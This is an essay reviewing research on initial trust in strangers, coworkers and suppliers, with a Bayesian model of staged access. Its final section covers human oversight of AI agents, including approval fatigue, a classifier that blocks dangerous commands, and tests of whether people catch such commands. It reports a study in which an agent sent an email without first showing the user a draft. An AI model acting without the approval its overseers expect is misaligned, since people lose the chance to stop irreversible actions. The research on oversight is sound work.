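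A second experiment, with 200 people and real money, compared trusting a partner with gambling at the same chance of a good outcome, which was based on the choices of 100 earlier players. Participants trusted a partner in 52% of decisions but gambled against a random number generator in 44%. They had information about the chances, so mistaken beliefs about strangers probably don't explain the gap. The gap is what one would expect if people feel obliged to trust. But participants were also more sensitive to the chances when dealing with a partner. Each extra percentage point in the chance of a good outcome raised the odds of trusting by 8.1% and the odds of gambling by 3.8%.

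That second result contradicts Fetchenhauer and Dunning's 2011 experiment, in which players who knew the odds were much less influenced by them when trusting a partner than when betting on an urn. An obligation should make the most difference when the odds are bad, because people will take a good bet without one. The 2011 experiment fitted this pattern, but in Evans and Krueger's data the gap between trusting and betting shrinks as the odds get worse. By a rough calculation from their estimates, it disappears when the chance of repayment falls a little below 40%.

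The settings may explain the difference. The 2011 players were students, while the 2017 players were online workers who made 24 decisions in a row with changing numbers, which probably encouraged them to calculate. Evans and Krueger also acknowledge that strangers online may not fully feel that they should trust each other.

The deciding test would be whether people trust a particular partner when they know the odds of repayment are poor. Players would make a single decision with real money, have time to think, and know that the chance of repayment is 30%. If clearly more of them trust a partner than bet on an urn with 30 winning balls out of 100, ignorance and inattention cannot explain the difference, and obligation becomes the most likely explanation. If the difference disappears, the excess trust in earlier games probably came from rules of thumb that people drop when they have better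 information. A third group, whose partners had to draw from the urn to decide on repayment, would show whether any remaining gap depends on the partner's character being in question.

### Suspicion and necessity at work

Most of this evidence comes from games with small sums. When Dunning and colleagues asked players why they had handed over money they hardly expected to see again, the most common answer was that they were risking only $5. Some of these players had refused to bet the same amount in a lottery, and could not explain the difference. Small stakes therefore can't be the whole reason for their trust, but they may make players more willing to trust out of politeness. A consultant might risk $5 to avoid insulting a newcomer but refuse to risk a client's files.

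People also seem to avoid showing suspicion when more is at stake. Dunning and colleagues cite research on financial advisers who tell clients about their conflicts of interest. Clients find the advice harder to reject after the disclosure, even though they have more reason to reject it, because doing so now suggests that they think the adviser is dishonest. Researchers call this insinuation anxiety. Similarly, people agree to requests for help partly because refusing would imply that the request was improper.

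Showing doubt can also make the other person less likely to honor the trust. Evans and Krueger describe experiments in which partners were less likely to repay someone who had taken a long time to decide or had bought insurance against betrayal. If colleagues react the same way, a consultant who visibly hesitates before sending the files could make the newcomer a little less careful with them. The consultant would then have a practical reason to hide any doubts, in addition to politeness.

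The closest evidence from workplaces comes from Baer (2015), in *They Have Their Reasons*, a doctoral dissertation on why supervisors trust their employees. Baer first asked 33 executives on an MBA programme for their reasons, and sorted the answers into five motives:

- to help the employee develop
- to do what a responsible supervisor ought to do
- to build a closer relationship
- to look like a good supervisor
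- to get the work done when there is no other way

Baer then surveyed 265 supervisors at Chinese manufacturers of electrical systems for railways. Each listed five employees, picked one at random, and answered questions about them. Supervisors trusted an employee more if they wanted a closer relationship (a standardized coefficient of 0.25), wanted to look good (0.18) or felt an obligation (0.13). These links held after controlling for how trusting supervisors were in general and how well they thought of the employee. Adding the motives to the analysis raised the share of variation in trust explained from 59% to 69%.

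None of the five motives was linked to better expectations of the employee once Baer controlled for the other factors. Baer's explanation is that a motive changes how people judge a risk without changing their opinion of the person. Two supervisors may both see a 30% chance that an employee will fail, but the one with a motive to trust regards 30% as low. The survey measured motives and trust but did not test this explanation directly.

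Wanting to develop staff made no separate difference to trust (−0.03). Supervisors with this motive did trust their employees more, but they also thought them more trustworthy, so the motive may mostly reflect a good opinion they already had of those employees. Necessity made no reliable difference either (−0.12), although one executive had explained, "I can't do everything myself."

The result for necessity makes sense because Baer measured willingness to be vulnerable, not actual delegation. If a report is due on Friday and only the newcomer is free to finish it, the consultant will send the files, but the deadline gives the consultant no reason to feel comfortable doing so. Krueger and colleagues point out that people who had no alternative may later describe the decision as trust, which would make necessity hard to detect in interviews.

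Baer's findings are weak evidence about first meetings, because every supervisor had known the employee for at least a year, and for 11.6 years on average. Baer suggests that motives might matter more with new employees, whom supervisors are still getting to know. Baer also asked supervisors why they "stick their neck out" for the employee, so those who trusted the employee most may have agreed more readily with any reason offered. Baer doubts that employees feel the same duty to trust their supervisors.

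Trust among coworkers may also depend on passing motives. In *Motivated to “Roll the Dice” on Trust*, Baer, Sessions and colleagues (2022) studied employees' goals from day to day. They argue that these goals, such as achievement, the company of others or security, change how willing people are to take risks that day, and therefore how much they trust a coworker. Experiments on such motives are still scarce, according to *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2022), a conference paper on trust in leaders.

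### Granting access while doubting

If people sometimes trust out of politeness, necessity or a wish to look good, their behaviour is a poor sign of what they believe. In the first of the 2009 studies, more than half of the players who handed over their money must have done so even though their own estimates implied it would not pay.

The consultant's access log has the same weakness. It records that the newcomer received the files on Monday, but not why. The consultant may have thought the newcomer honest, wanted to avoid an awkward conversation, or needed the report by Friday. A second consultant who sees the entry may wrongly conclude that a colleague has vetted the newcomer, and hand over another client's files. Both would then have granted access without good reason to think the newcomer reliable.

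Theorists who say that trust starts low may be right about beliefs, even where people act trustingly from the first day. Dunning and colleagues recommend studying beliefs, feelings and behaviour separately. A firm that wants to know what the consultant thinks of a newcomer should therefore ask privately for an estimate, such as how many out of 100 similar newcomers would mishandle a file.

A firm can also let people hold back without being rude. If every newcomer has to pass the same check before receiving client files, waiting for the result doesn't question anyone's character. The consultant is then in much the same position as the players whose partners had to flip a coin.

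## What a track record changes, and how gradual models can start high

Once the newcomer has passed the firm's check and worked on the client's account for a month, the consultant has seen whether the files came back on time and whether the newcomer admitted mistakes. This is better evidence than a badge or a first impression. In the gradual models, trust grows out of such a track record. But if trust is already high on the first morning, good conduct has less room to raise it. The track record may then mostly change the consultant's reasons for trusting or make the consultant more certain, and bad conduct may lower trust.

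### Before and after seeing a teammate work

Robert and colleagues measured trust at both points. They gave 203 business students a sham test made of optical illusions and told all of them that they were "grounding-oriented", meaning that they saw the whole picture before the details. The participants then read about Tom, Jane and Peter, three fictional students with similar backgrounds who were about to start a team project. The researchers described only Tom as grounding-oriented, so that participants would see him as a member of their own group. Participants rated how much they trusted each of the three.

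Next, the students read what the three had supposedly said to each other over two weeks of work. Jane kept her promises but made errors. Peter did skilled work but finished late and showed no concern for the team. Tom cared about the others but was neither capable nor reliable. The students judged each teammate's ability, integrity and benevolence, and rated how much they would trust each one on another similar project. The table gives standardized coefficients for the influences on trusting beliefs.

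| Influence on trusting beliefs | Before reading about behaviour | After reading about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Favouring one's own (invented) group | 0.132 | 0.025 |
| Teammate's perceived ability | – | 0.422 |
| Teammate's perceived integrity | – | 0.298 |
| Teammate's perceived benevolence | – | 0.138 |

After the students had read about the teammates' behaviour, the coefficients for disposition and group did not differ reliably from zero. The two columns are not quite comparable, though, because the second analysis also holds constant what the students thought of each teammate. The simple correlation between disposition and trusting beliefs, which holds nothing constant, fell from 0.33 to 0.14. Disposition therefore lost most of its influence, though probably not as much as the coefficients suggest.

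Students who had been more willing to depend on a teammate at the start were also more willing after reading the messages (0.217), even when the analysis accounted for their new beliefs and for how risky they thought the project was. Robert and colleagues conclude that early judgements affect how people interpret later behaviour. If the students had read the messages in a biased way, their first impressions should have changed how they rated ability or integrity, but the analysis did not test that. The link between early and later willingness could also arise because some students have a trusting stance or tend to tick high numbers, which would raise their answers both times.

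The study has the usual limits of vignettes, which are short written scenarios. The students had no real teammates and no grade at stake. They read two weeks' worth of behaviour in about 45 minutes, and the researchers had written it to make each teammate's strong point easy to see. Real colleagues' behaviour gives scattered, ambiguous hints over months. But every student saw exactly the same behaviour, which no experiment with live teams could ensure. Robert and colleagues also cite a review in which vignette studies and other studies found almost the same correlation (0.34 and 0.33), although that review dealt with how people react to decisions.

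Each student rated three teammates, but the analysis treated the 609 ratings as independent, which can make results look more certain than they are. The measured influences explained 16% of the variation in trusting intentions before the students knew about the behaviour and 56% afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that trust based on knowledge can be stronger. But the increase shows only that the students' answers fitted together more closely, which could also happen if they had little trust in their teammates.

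Studies that did not use vignettes also suggest that the basis of trust shifts, though their evidence is less dramatic. Disposition to trust mattered less among visitors to the legal advice website after they had seen the site, and it did not predict how trust grew among the trainee accountants.

### What people learn from a partner's behaviour

Repeated trust games show whether trust rises or falls with experience, because players meet the same partner many times. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, participants rated photographs of six White and six Arab men for trustworthiness and then played the game with these men. Fair partners repaid in 75% of rounds and unfair partners in 25%, whatever their ethnicity. According to the study's full title, this experience reduced the participants' bias.

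The pooled analysis by Duncan and colleagues, with 8,285 participants, measured how much people's investment in a partner changed between the first round and the last. The share of the multiplied money that the partner returned mattered far more than anything else. By a rough calculation from one of the models, people with no prior information about a partner reduced their investment by about 1.15 standard deviations if the partner returned nothing and increased it by about 0.2 if the partner returned half. Investment stayed level when the partner returned about 42%.

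That turning point suggests that players start with moderately high expectations. If they had expected almost nothing, even a stingy partner would have pleased them. By the same calculation, investment would fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation even if the partner returned a third of the tripled money, which is enough for the investor to break even. Some of the fall has another cause, since investment dropped more in games between two real people than in games against a programmed partner. This is probably because players stop investing when no future rounds remain in which a reputation could matter.

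The number of rounds made no reliable difference, so longer acquaintance does not raise trust by itself, at least within a single session. Every study in the analysis took place on one day. Duncan and colleagues also found signs of possible publication bias, so their estimates may be too large.

Prior beliefs can slow this learning. In 13 studies, Duncan and colleagues told participants something about a partner's honesty or morality, or let them see it. When that information was bad, the partner's later conduct had only about a third of its usual effect. When a partner returned half of the money, participants' investment rose by about 0.54 standard deviations if the earlier information was neutral and about 0.23 if it was bad. The researchers suggest that people avoid a partner they expect to cheat, and that avoidance leads to more avoidance.

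The finding is not general, because it disappeared when all kinds of prior information were pooled. In the eight studies that compared insiders with outsiders, the partner's group had no reliable effect on learning, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Some first impressions do last. *The Joint Effect and Mechanism of Facial Trustworthiness and Social Value Orientation* reports that prosocial people, who care about what others receive, kept placing more trust in partners with trustworthy faces, regardless of how often those partners repaid.

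### Two years with the same supplier

Evidence from working relationships fits the gradual models less well than one might expect. Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, surveyed buyers of car parts at Ford and Chrysler and analysed 143 relationships with suppliers. They expected trust to be higher in older relationships. They measured age in three ways: how long the firms had dealt with each other, how long the supplier had made the part, and how long the buyer had been in contact with the supplier's representative. None of these was reliably related to trust.

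Gulati and Sytch then looked for a point at which history began to matter. They found one only for contact between individuals, at 25 months, after which longer contact was associated with more trust. They describe the earlier period as ambivalent, with the two sides testing each other and hardly any trust forming.

Their estimates also allow a different reading. Before 25 months, trust was lower where contact had lasted longer, though this fell just short of statistical significance. By a rough calculation, trust on a seven-point scale was about 0.6 points lower at 25 months than at six months, and had recovered about 0.35 points by the end of the sixth year. If the early decline is real, buyers and representatives began with a good deal of trust, lost some as problems came up, and regained part of it, which is closer to the 1998 account than to a slow start.

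Neither reading is secure. The survey took place at one time, so it compares relationships of different ages and does not follow any of them over time. Buyers may have stopped dealing with representatives they distrusted, which would make old relationships look better. Gulati and Sytch also tried many possible turning points before settling on 25 months, and a search like that can find a pattern in chance variation. In an older study they quote, managers of French engineering firms thought it took one to three years to judge a subcontractor, while another study put the threshold at five years.

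Only nine of the 143 pairs of firms in the sample had also dealt with each other for less than five years. A buyer who had just started handling a supplier therefore inherited the firm's experience with it, so even the shortest contacts in the survey were not between strangers.

### Fragile and robust trust

In the 1998 model by McKnight and his co-authors, early trust is fragile when it rests mainly on assumptions, when few of the possible sources support it, and when the situation seems risky. It is more robust when several sources agree, and when people interpret new events in ways that preserve their existing beliefs. A consultant who trusts a newcomer only because of a pleasant first conversation should lose that trust more easily than one who has also read a strong reference and knows that the firm screens its staff.

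According to Lewicki and colleagues, behavioural theories assume that people update their trust in a roughly Bayesian way, combining an earlier estimate with each new piece of evidence. The following model does this to illustrate the difference between fragile and robust trust. Its numbers are invented, and no study has estimated them.

Suppose that the consultant's starting estimate is equivalent to having already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. If the newcomer then handles *s* jobs well and *f* jobs badly, the estimated probability that the next job will go well is

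(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

Suppose one consultant starts with 4 imagined successes and 1 imagined failure, and another starts with 40 and 10. Both have an estimate of 4/5, or 0.80, so a questionnaire would record the same initial trust for both. After one real failure, the first consultant's estimate falls to 4/6, or 0.67, and the second's only to 40/51, or 0.78.

The trust a job requires depends on the stakes. If a failure loses 90 and a success gains 10, relying on the newcomer produces a net gain on average only when the estimate is above 0.90. The table shows how long each consultant takes to reach 0.90 without a failure. It also shows how many failures in a row would bring the estimate below 0.50, the level needed when a failure loses only as much as a success gains. The third row adds someone who starts undecided.

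| Imagined successes and failures | Starting estimate | After one failure | Successes in a row to pass 0.90 | Failures in a row to fall below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 51 | 31 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9 | 1 |

The undecided consultant passes 0.90 after 9 successes, long before the one who started at a firm 0.80. So how quickly people trust someone with serious matters can depend more on how firm their first estimate is than on how high it is. Firm trust is also dangerous when it is mistaken, because the consultant who starts with 40 and 10 would keep handing over ordinary jobs through 30 failures in a row.

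A large number of imagined cases means that newcomers are much alike, not simply that the consultant has known many of them. If nearly everyone in a group handles about 80% of jobs well, a single failure is mostly bad luck. The average may also be 80% when some people handle almost every job well and others do most of them badly, but then a single failure is strong evidence about the person. A firm that has employed thousands of people should still start with something like 4 and 1 if those people differed widely. Professional training that makes people more alike would justify a firmer estimate.

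The model also casts doubt on the familiar observation that trust grows slowly and collapses quickly, because it predicts this pattern only when trust starts high. For the consultant who starts with 4 successes and 1 failure, another success raises the estimate by about 0.03 and another failure lowers it by about 0.13, four times as much. The failure has a larger effect because the consultant expected a success, so no special sensitivity to betrayal is needed to explain it. For someone who starts with 1 success and 4 failures, an estimate of 0.20, a success changes the estimate four times as much as a failure. Theorists who assume that trust starts low therefore need another explanation for slow growth and steep decline, such as people minding losses more than they enjoy gains.

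People do not follow the formula exactly. Duncan and colleagues note that some cling to what they already believe and others give too much weight to the latest event. The first error would make early trust more robust than the formula implies, and the second would make it more fragile.

### Trusting in order to learn

Under the formula, the estimate changes only when the newcomer gets a job to do. Suppose a consultant starts with an estimate of 0.20 and needs at least 0.50 to hand over ordinary work, but the newcomer would in fact handle 90% of jobs well. The consultant never hands over any work, so the estimate stays at 0.20. If the firm made the consultant hand over ten jobs, nine successes and one failure would raise it to 10/15, or 0.67.

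Too much initial trust, by contrast, corrects itself. Suppose a consultant starts with counts of 4 successes and 1 failure, but the newcomer handles only 30% of jobs well. Ten jobs will on average bring three successes and seven failures. The estimate then falls to 7/15, or 0.47, and the consultant stops relying on the newcomer. This difference is why Fetchenhauer thinks people stay too pessimistic about strangers.

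Trusting someone can therefore be worthwhile even when the first job loses money on average. Suppose a newcomer is equally likely to be someone who always handles files carefully or someone who never does. A job done carefully is worth $100, and a job done carelessly loses $150. The first job loses $25 on average, so a consultant who thinks only about that job should refuse. But suppose ten jobs are coming up. If the newcomer turns out to be careful, the firm earns $1,000. If not, it loses $150 on the first job and gives the rest to someone else. The average gain is $425, and even two upcoming jobs would be enough to make the trial worthwhile.

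A calculating person thus has a reason other than optimism to trust a new colleague. This may help explain why, in two studies that Duncan and colleagues cite, people invested more in repeated games than in single ones. It doesn't explain trust in the original trust game, in which each pair played only once and the first player could not use what he or she had learned.

People who refuse to trust can usually still get some evidence. The consultant can ask a colleague who did give the newcomer some files. Some experimenters also show each player how a partner would have behaved in rounds where the player invested nothing. Duncan and colleagues found that this information made no reliable difference to learning, which suggests that a lack of feedback did not seriously hinder learning in most of the games. They did not test whether the information helps people who start out distrustful, for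 whom it should matter most.

### When the stakes rise

The model assumes that the newcomer behaves the same way whatever is at stake. But someone planning to sell a valuable file would have every reason to handle the first 50 low-value ones perfectly. If 15% of newcomers would do this, then however many small jobs go well, the chance that a newcomer will also behave well on a large one can never exceed 85%, which is below the 90% that the large job requires. If only 5% would do this, the limit is 95%, and small jobs can provide enough evidence.

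The opposite error is also possible, because a careless person may take more care when the file is important. Either way, small jobs are weaker evidence about large ones than the formula implies. Gulati and Sytch argue that people can demonstrate trustworthiness only in situations of risk and uncertainty. They say trust takes so long to form because partners who begin cautiously give each other few chances to do this.

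Perceived risk can also change as people learn. In the study of the fictional teammates, the students' average rating of the project's risk rose from 2.69 to 3.75 after they read about the face-to-face meetings, and from 3.43 to 4.17 when the same conversation took place by email. This may be because they had just read about errors and missed deadlines. A track record can make people better informed about a colleague but also less willing to depend on anyone for that kind of work.

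### Four ways to revise the gradual models

The simplest revision is to let trust start high and keep everything else. Experience still changes trust, as in the formula, but the starting estimate comes from disposition, categories and the setting. The drawback is that the model no longer implies that trust grows. If people's starting estimates are about right, trust will rise for some colleagues, fall for others and stay level on average. It will grow on average only if people start out too pessimistic, as the players in the 2009 studies did. The repeated games fit this version well, since investment rose or fell according to what the partner did.

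For a firm, this makes probation a way of sorting people. By the end of it, supervisors should trust some newcomers less than they did on the first day. If they trust everyone more, either the firm underestimated its recruits or the probation gave them no chance to fail.

Robert and colleagues propose instead that swift trust and knowledge-based trust are separate, and that people move from one to the other. Their main evidence is that disposition and group membership lost their influence once the students knew about behaviour. But a single process would produce the same result. In the formula, the consultant's opinion starts out as just the starting estimate. If that estimate is worth five imagined cases, it makes up half of the opinion after five real jobs and 9% after 50. The lasting effect of first impressions fits a single process at least as well, because the starting estimate always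 keeps some weight, whereas after a complete change from one form of trust to another, first impressions should have no effect.

An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by varying how much behaviour people see. The influence of categories should fade steadily with each new observation if there is a single process, but drop sharply once people have seen enough to judge the individual if there are two. Robert and colleagues asked how much knowledge triggers the change but did not test this, since their students went from no information to two weeks of it in one step.

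They therefore recommend that managers first encourage newcomers to identify with the group, and later give colleagues chances to see what each person can do. The first step raises trust without making anybody more reliable, so a firm that follows this advice should hold back its riskiest work until the second has begun.

Another option is that certainty and scope grow while the level of trust may hardly change. Suppose that the consultant who starts with 4 and 1 sees the newcomer handle 32 of 40 jobs well. The estimate is 36/45, still 0.80, but the range of plausible values has narrowed. One standard deviation on either side of the estimate covers 0.64 to 0.96 at the start and about 0.74 to 0.86 at the end. The consultant can now plan around the newcomer, for instance by having someone check for the one job in five that is likely to go wrong. This resembles knowledge-based trust, in which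 even a predictable fault can help build trust.

The scope of trust can grow too. The consultant may trust the newcomer with meeting notes at first, then with client files, and eventually with negotiating a contract, and feel equally comfortable at each step. The consultant's answer to the survey question "How much do you trust this colleague?" would stay the same throughout. This version keeps the gradual models' hardest claim to deny, that people seldom hand over their most important affairs at once. It also explains why the length of a relationship predicts trust scores so badly. However, there is little direct evidence for it, because researchers have mostly measured levels of trust. It implies that the firm should widen access step by step during probation, and should not rely on supervisors' trust ratings to decide when to do so.

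The last revision keeps the three stages but allows trust to be high in the first. According to Lewicki and colleagues, people in that stage decide how much to trust by weighing reputation, rewards for being trustworthy and deterrents against cheating, all of which can be strong before two people have met. If a contractor would lose a licence and pay a heavy penalty for leaking a file, the consultant has good reason for high calculus-based trust on the first day.

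This works for employees and contractors, but not for anonymous players who face no penalty. Gulati and Sytch also give two reasons why calculation should take time. Firms often learn which safeguards a contract needs only after something goes wrong, and a threat to punish misconduct becomes believable only once the other side has seen it carried out. Their survey could not test this because it did not separate trust based on calculation from other kinds.

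If early trust comes from calculation, good conduct during probation is weak evidence of how a newcomer will behave afterwards. The newcomer may be behaving well because the firm can still dismiss him or her easily. In that case, the firm should keep some of the incentives in place after probation, or relax them temporarily before it ends and see whether the newcomer's conduct changes.

### Whether the 1998 article overstated the conflict

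All four revisions preserve most of what the gradual theorists said, which suggests that the paradox was partly a matter of presentation. Gulati and Sytch report Blau as claiming that partners move only gradually from less risky to more risky dealings. Sending a stranger $5 in an experiment is a small risk, so it doesn't contradict him. The experiment also ended after one exchange, so it couldn't show whether trust grows. Gulati and Sytch expected trust to grow with history, but they accept that partners need some trust to begin cooperating at all, and say that firms often assess each other beforehand.

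High initial trust does conflict with theories that hold that trust starts low, as the behavioural family does, and with any theory in which people act only on incentives. The 1998 article was also right that the gradual models did not explain where a starting estimate comes from. The formula needs values for *a* and *b*, and the older theories offered little explanation of either.

Gulati and Sytch also point out that many studies had used the length of a relationship to measure how much two firms trusted each other. That measure fails if trust can start high and fall, or stay level for years, and they warn against using it without qualification.

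### Probation and staged access

A firm can build on early trust without depending on it by setting a minimum estimate for each level of access. If the gain is 10, access is worthwhile above an estimate of 0.50 when the loss is 10, above 0.80 when it is 40, and above 0.90 when it is 90. The newcomer who starts with 4 and 1 could begin ordinary work at once, move up to the middle level after one success, and reach the top after six.

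If the newcomer handles one sensitive file a week, six successes take six weeks, which fits within a three-month probation. But one failure raises the number of successes needed from 6 to 15, and the probation would end before the newcomer could reach the top level. Someone who starts with 40 and 10 would need 51 weeks even without a failure, so the firm would do better to lower the possible loss, for example by limiting access to one client's files at a time.

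These numbers rest on the assumption that every file is equally informative. A firm can learn more from each file by giving newcomers work they could plausibly get wrong and checking the results without watching every step. If it supervised them constantly during probation, it would learn as little as the managers in Strickland's experiment learned from close monitoring. Each new level of access also needs its own period of observation, because good conduct at one level is only partial evidence of good conduct at the next.

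## Whether overseers of new AI systems start with unearned trust

Firms now have to decide on probation and staged access for software as well as for people. Suppose the consultant's firm replaces the contractor with an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out its own steps, such as opening files and sending emails. The consultant becomes its overseer, responsible for checking and limiting what it does. On the first morning, the consultant has seen none of the agent's work, so any trust in the agent is unearned, though that trust may turn out to be justified.

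Researchers have measured such trust by asking people how often they expect a system to be right (stated belief), recording whether they accept its outputs (reliance), or looking at what they let it do without approval (permissions). These measures can give different results for the same person. The consultant may expect the agent to be right 95% of the time, reread every draft it writes, and never notice that its settings let it send emails without approval.

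To tell whether people trust an agent too much, researchers need to know which of its answers were correct, as well as how often people accepted them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

### What people expect before they see a system work

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on stated belief. In the study, 240 American adults worked with what looked like a single AI assistant on three tasks, which were finding grammar mistakes, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the next answer was to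 be right. On each of ten items, they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct solution and gave a new estimate.

Participants' starting estimates had almost nothing to do with the assistant's real accuracy. In the second and third tasks, they started about 2.5 points lower on pictures than on grammar, once the analysis adjusted for their conclusions from the previous task, even though the assistant was three times as accurate on pictures. By a rough calculation from the same analysis, someone who finished one task thinking the assistant was right half the time would expect it to be right about 50% to 75% of the time in the next, depending mostly on how much the person knew about AI. That range is far too high for the grammar task and too low for the picture task.

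The researchers chose the 30% figure, and current AI systems are much better at grammar. Participants may have had expectations that were sensible for real products but that the script made wrong. Their starting estimates did not vary with the task, so the same moderate optimism could be too much trust in one task and too little in another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people generally expect too much of AI.

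Participants then revised their estimates slowly. Before each task, they also said what their estimate would be if the next answer were right, and if it were wrong. These hypothetical estimates show how firm the current one is. Someone who starts at 60%, and would move to 64% after a right answer and 54% after a wrong one, is treating the estimate as if it rested on nine earlier cases. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as their hypothetical estimates implied.

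Suppose the person who starts at 60% sees the assistant get three out of ten answers right. If the starting estimate carries as much weight as nine observed cases, it should fall to 44%. If the person updates half as much as they should, it would fall only to 52%. Some of this slowness may be an artefact, because errors in the benchmark make people look slower to learn than they are. The strictest version of the analysis discarded inconsistent answers to the hypothetical questions and used 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials. The looser versions gave almost the same result.

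Participants' beliefs about the assistant only moderately affected how much they relied on it. When their estimate of the assistant was ten points higher, the odds that they let it answer were about 20% higher, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. The effect was moderate partly because participants could also answer the question themselves, an option that people in a trust game do not have.

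### Reliance: too much and too little

Reviews of how people use algorithms report both too little trust and too much. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice that they know to be more accurate than their own judgement, even when this costs them money. It also describes algorithm appreciation, in which people follow identical advice more readily if it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Which one occurs depends on the context.

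Timing may explain part of the difference. According to *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found aversion to algorithms after people had seen one make a mistake, while Logg and colleagues (2019) found appreciation in other settings. If people tend to start with appreciation and turn away after an error, they are behaving as we would expect of anyone who starts with a high estimate.

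But not all resistance fits this account. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) mentions people who resist algorithms even for recommending jokes, where an earlier mistake could hardly matter. It also reports that the order in which errors appear affects over-reliance, and that excessive trust can make a person and an AI perform worse together than either would alone.

How much people rely on AI agents at work seems to depend on what they can check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 software developers, 16 of whom used coding agents at least several times a week. Many read the code closely when it was going into a large system that colleagues depended on. One approved every line, and another reviewed agents' code more strictly than a person's. Some let agents work freely on prototypes that nobody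 would use for long.

The developers deferred to the agent most in areas they knew least about. One said there was usually no choice but to trust the model when working with a software library they had never used. Another had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Mistakes are hardest to notice in an unfamiliar language, so a careful overseer would want more checking there, but the developers may not have been able to check any better. Much of this reliance came from necessity, so it is weak evidence of how trustworthy they thought the agent was.

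The experiment with the scripted assistant also supports this. Among participants who had the same opinion of the assistant, those who were 20 points less confident in their own ability had about 36% higher odds of letting it answer. On the first item of a task, however, Biswas and colleagues found that confidence had only a small effect, which they could not distinguish from zero. The finding therefore applies better to reliance over a whole task than to reliance on a first output.

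The interviews have a similar limit. The developers were experienced users, and 12 of them worked for the same company as the researchers. They were giving unfamiliar work to a familiar kind of agent rather than a new one.

One survey suggests that early reliance on AI systems is low, though that isn't necessarily a sign of distrust. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 410 developers by Jenny Liang, Chenyang Yang and Brad Myers. Even developers who used AI programming assistants every day accepted few of their suggestions at first. The assistants of that time made many useless suggestions, which a developer could dismiss at a glance. The acceptance rate also doesn't show how carefully developers checked the suggestions they did accept. Today's agents write whole features at a time, so an old acceptance rate for short suggestions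 is a poor guide to how people treat these agents.

### What people let an agent do

Permissions matter most for an agent, because an agent can act before anyone has read its output. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but few had much experience with agents. Before they started, 15 worried about security and unintended actions, 14 about privacy and 13 about accuracy. The students then gave the agent five everyday tasks and rated it after each on scales from 1 to 5.

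| Task | Trust | Wish to approve actions first | Perceived success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Recommending one of three internships | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

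The students trusted the agent fairly well except with the email, which it sent without showing them a draft. All 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused first. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, but not because of high stakes alone. The students trusted the agent about as much on the highest-stakes task, the assignment check, as on the harmless ones.

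That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, as they acknowledge, because the email task differed from the others in several ways. It also received the lowest rating for success, so the students may have been reacting partly to weaker work. The assignment check was safe for another reason, since the agent only gave its opinion and the student kept control of the submission.

The study also provides less evidence about starting permissions than it seems to, because the researchers set up the agent's access themselves and the students rated it after seeing what it did. A student who saw an email go out unread and then wanted to approve emails might not have thought to ask for this beforehand. The agent used a test email account and invented documents, so the students had nothing of their own to lose.

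In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its AI models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

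This is close to what the gradual models predict, except that trust starts well above zero. But new users are defined as those with fewer than 50 sessions, so the 20% includes people who had used the agent dozens of times. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier reprint, 2026), Anthropic adds that part of the increase may come from users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

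Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from about 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Counting only approvals would suggest that they had stopped overseeing the agent, although some were probably overseeing it better.

### Approving without reading

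In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most Claude Code plans to "auto mode", in which the agent keeps working except when a classifier blocks a command it classifies as dangerous. A user's starting permissions now mostly reflect the company's decision, so researchers can no longer use them to measure the user's trust.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change by pointing out that users had approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, many probably by reflex. A high approval rate is not a mistake in itself, since most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes ten seconds, catching one dangerous command takes about 2.8 hours of reading. Skimming makes sense if the damage would take an hour to repair, but not if the command could delete a client's database.

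Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison writes that 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and that a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request partway through each session. Hyrax, a software site, reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

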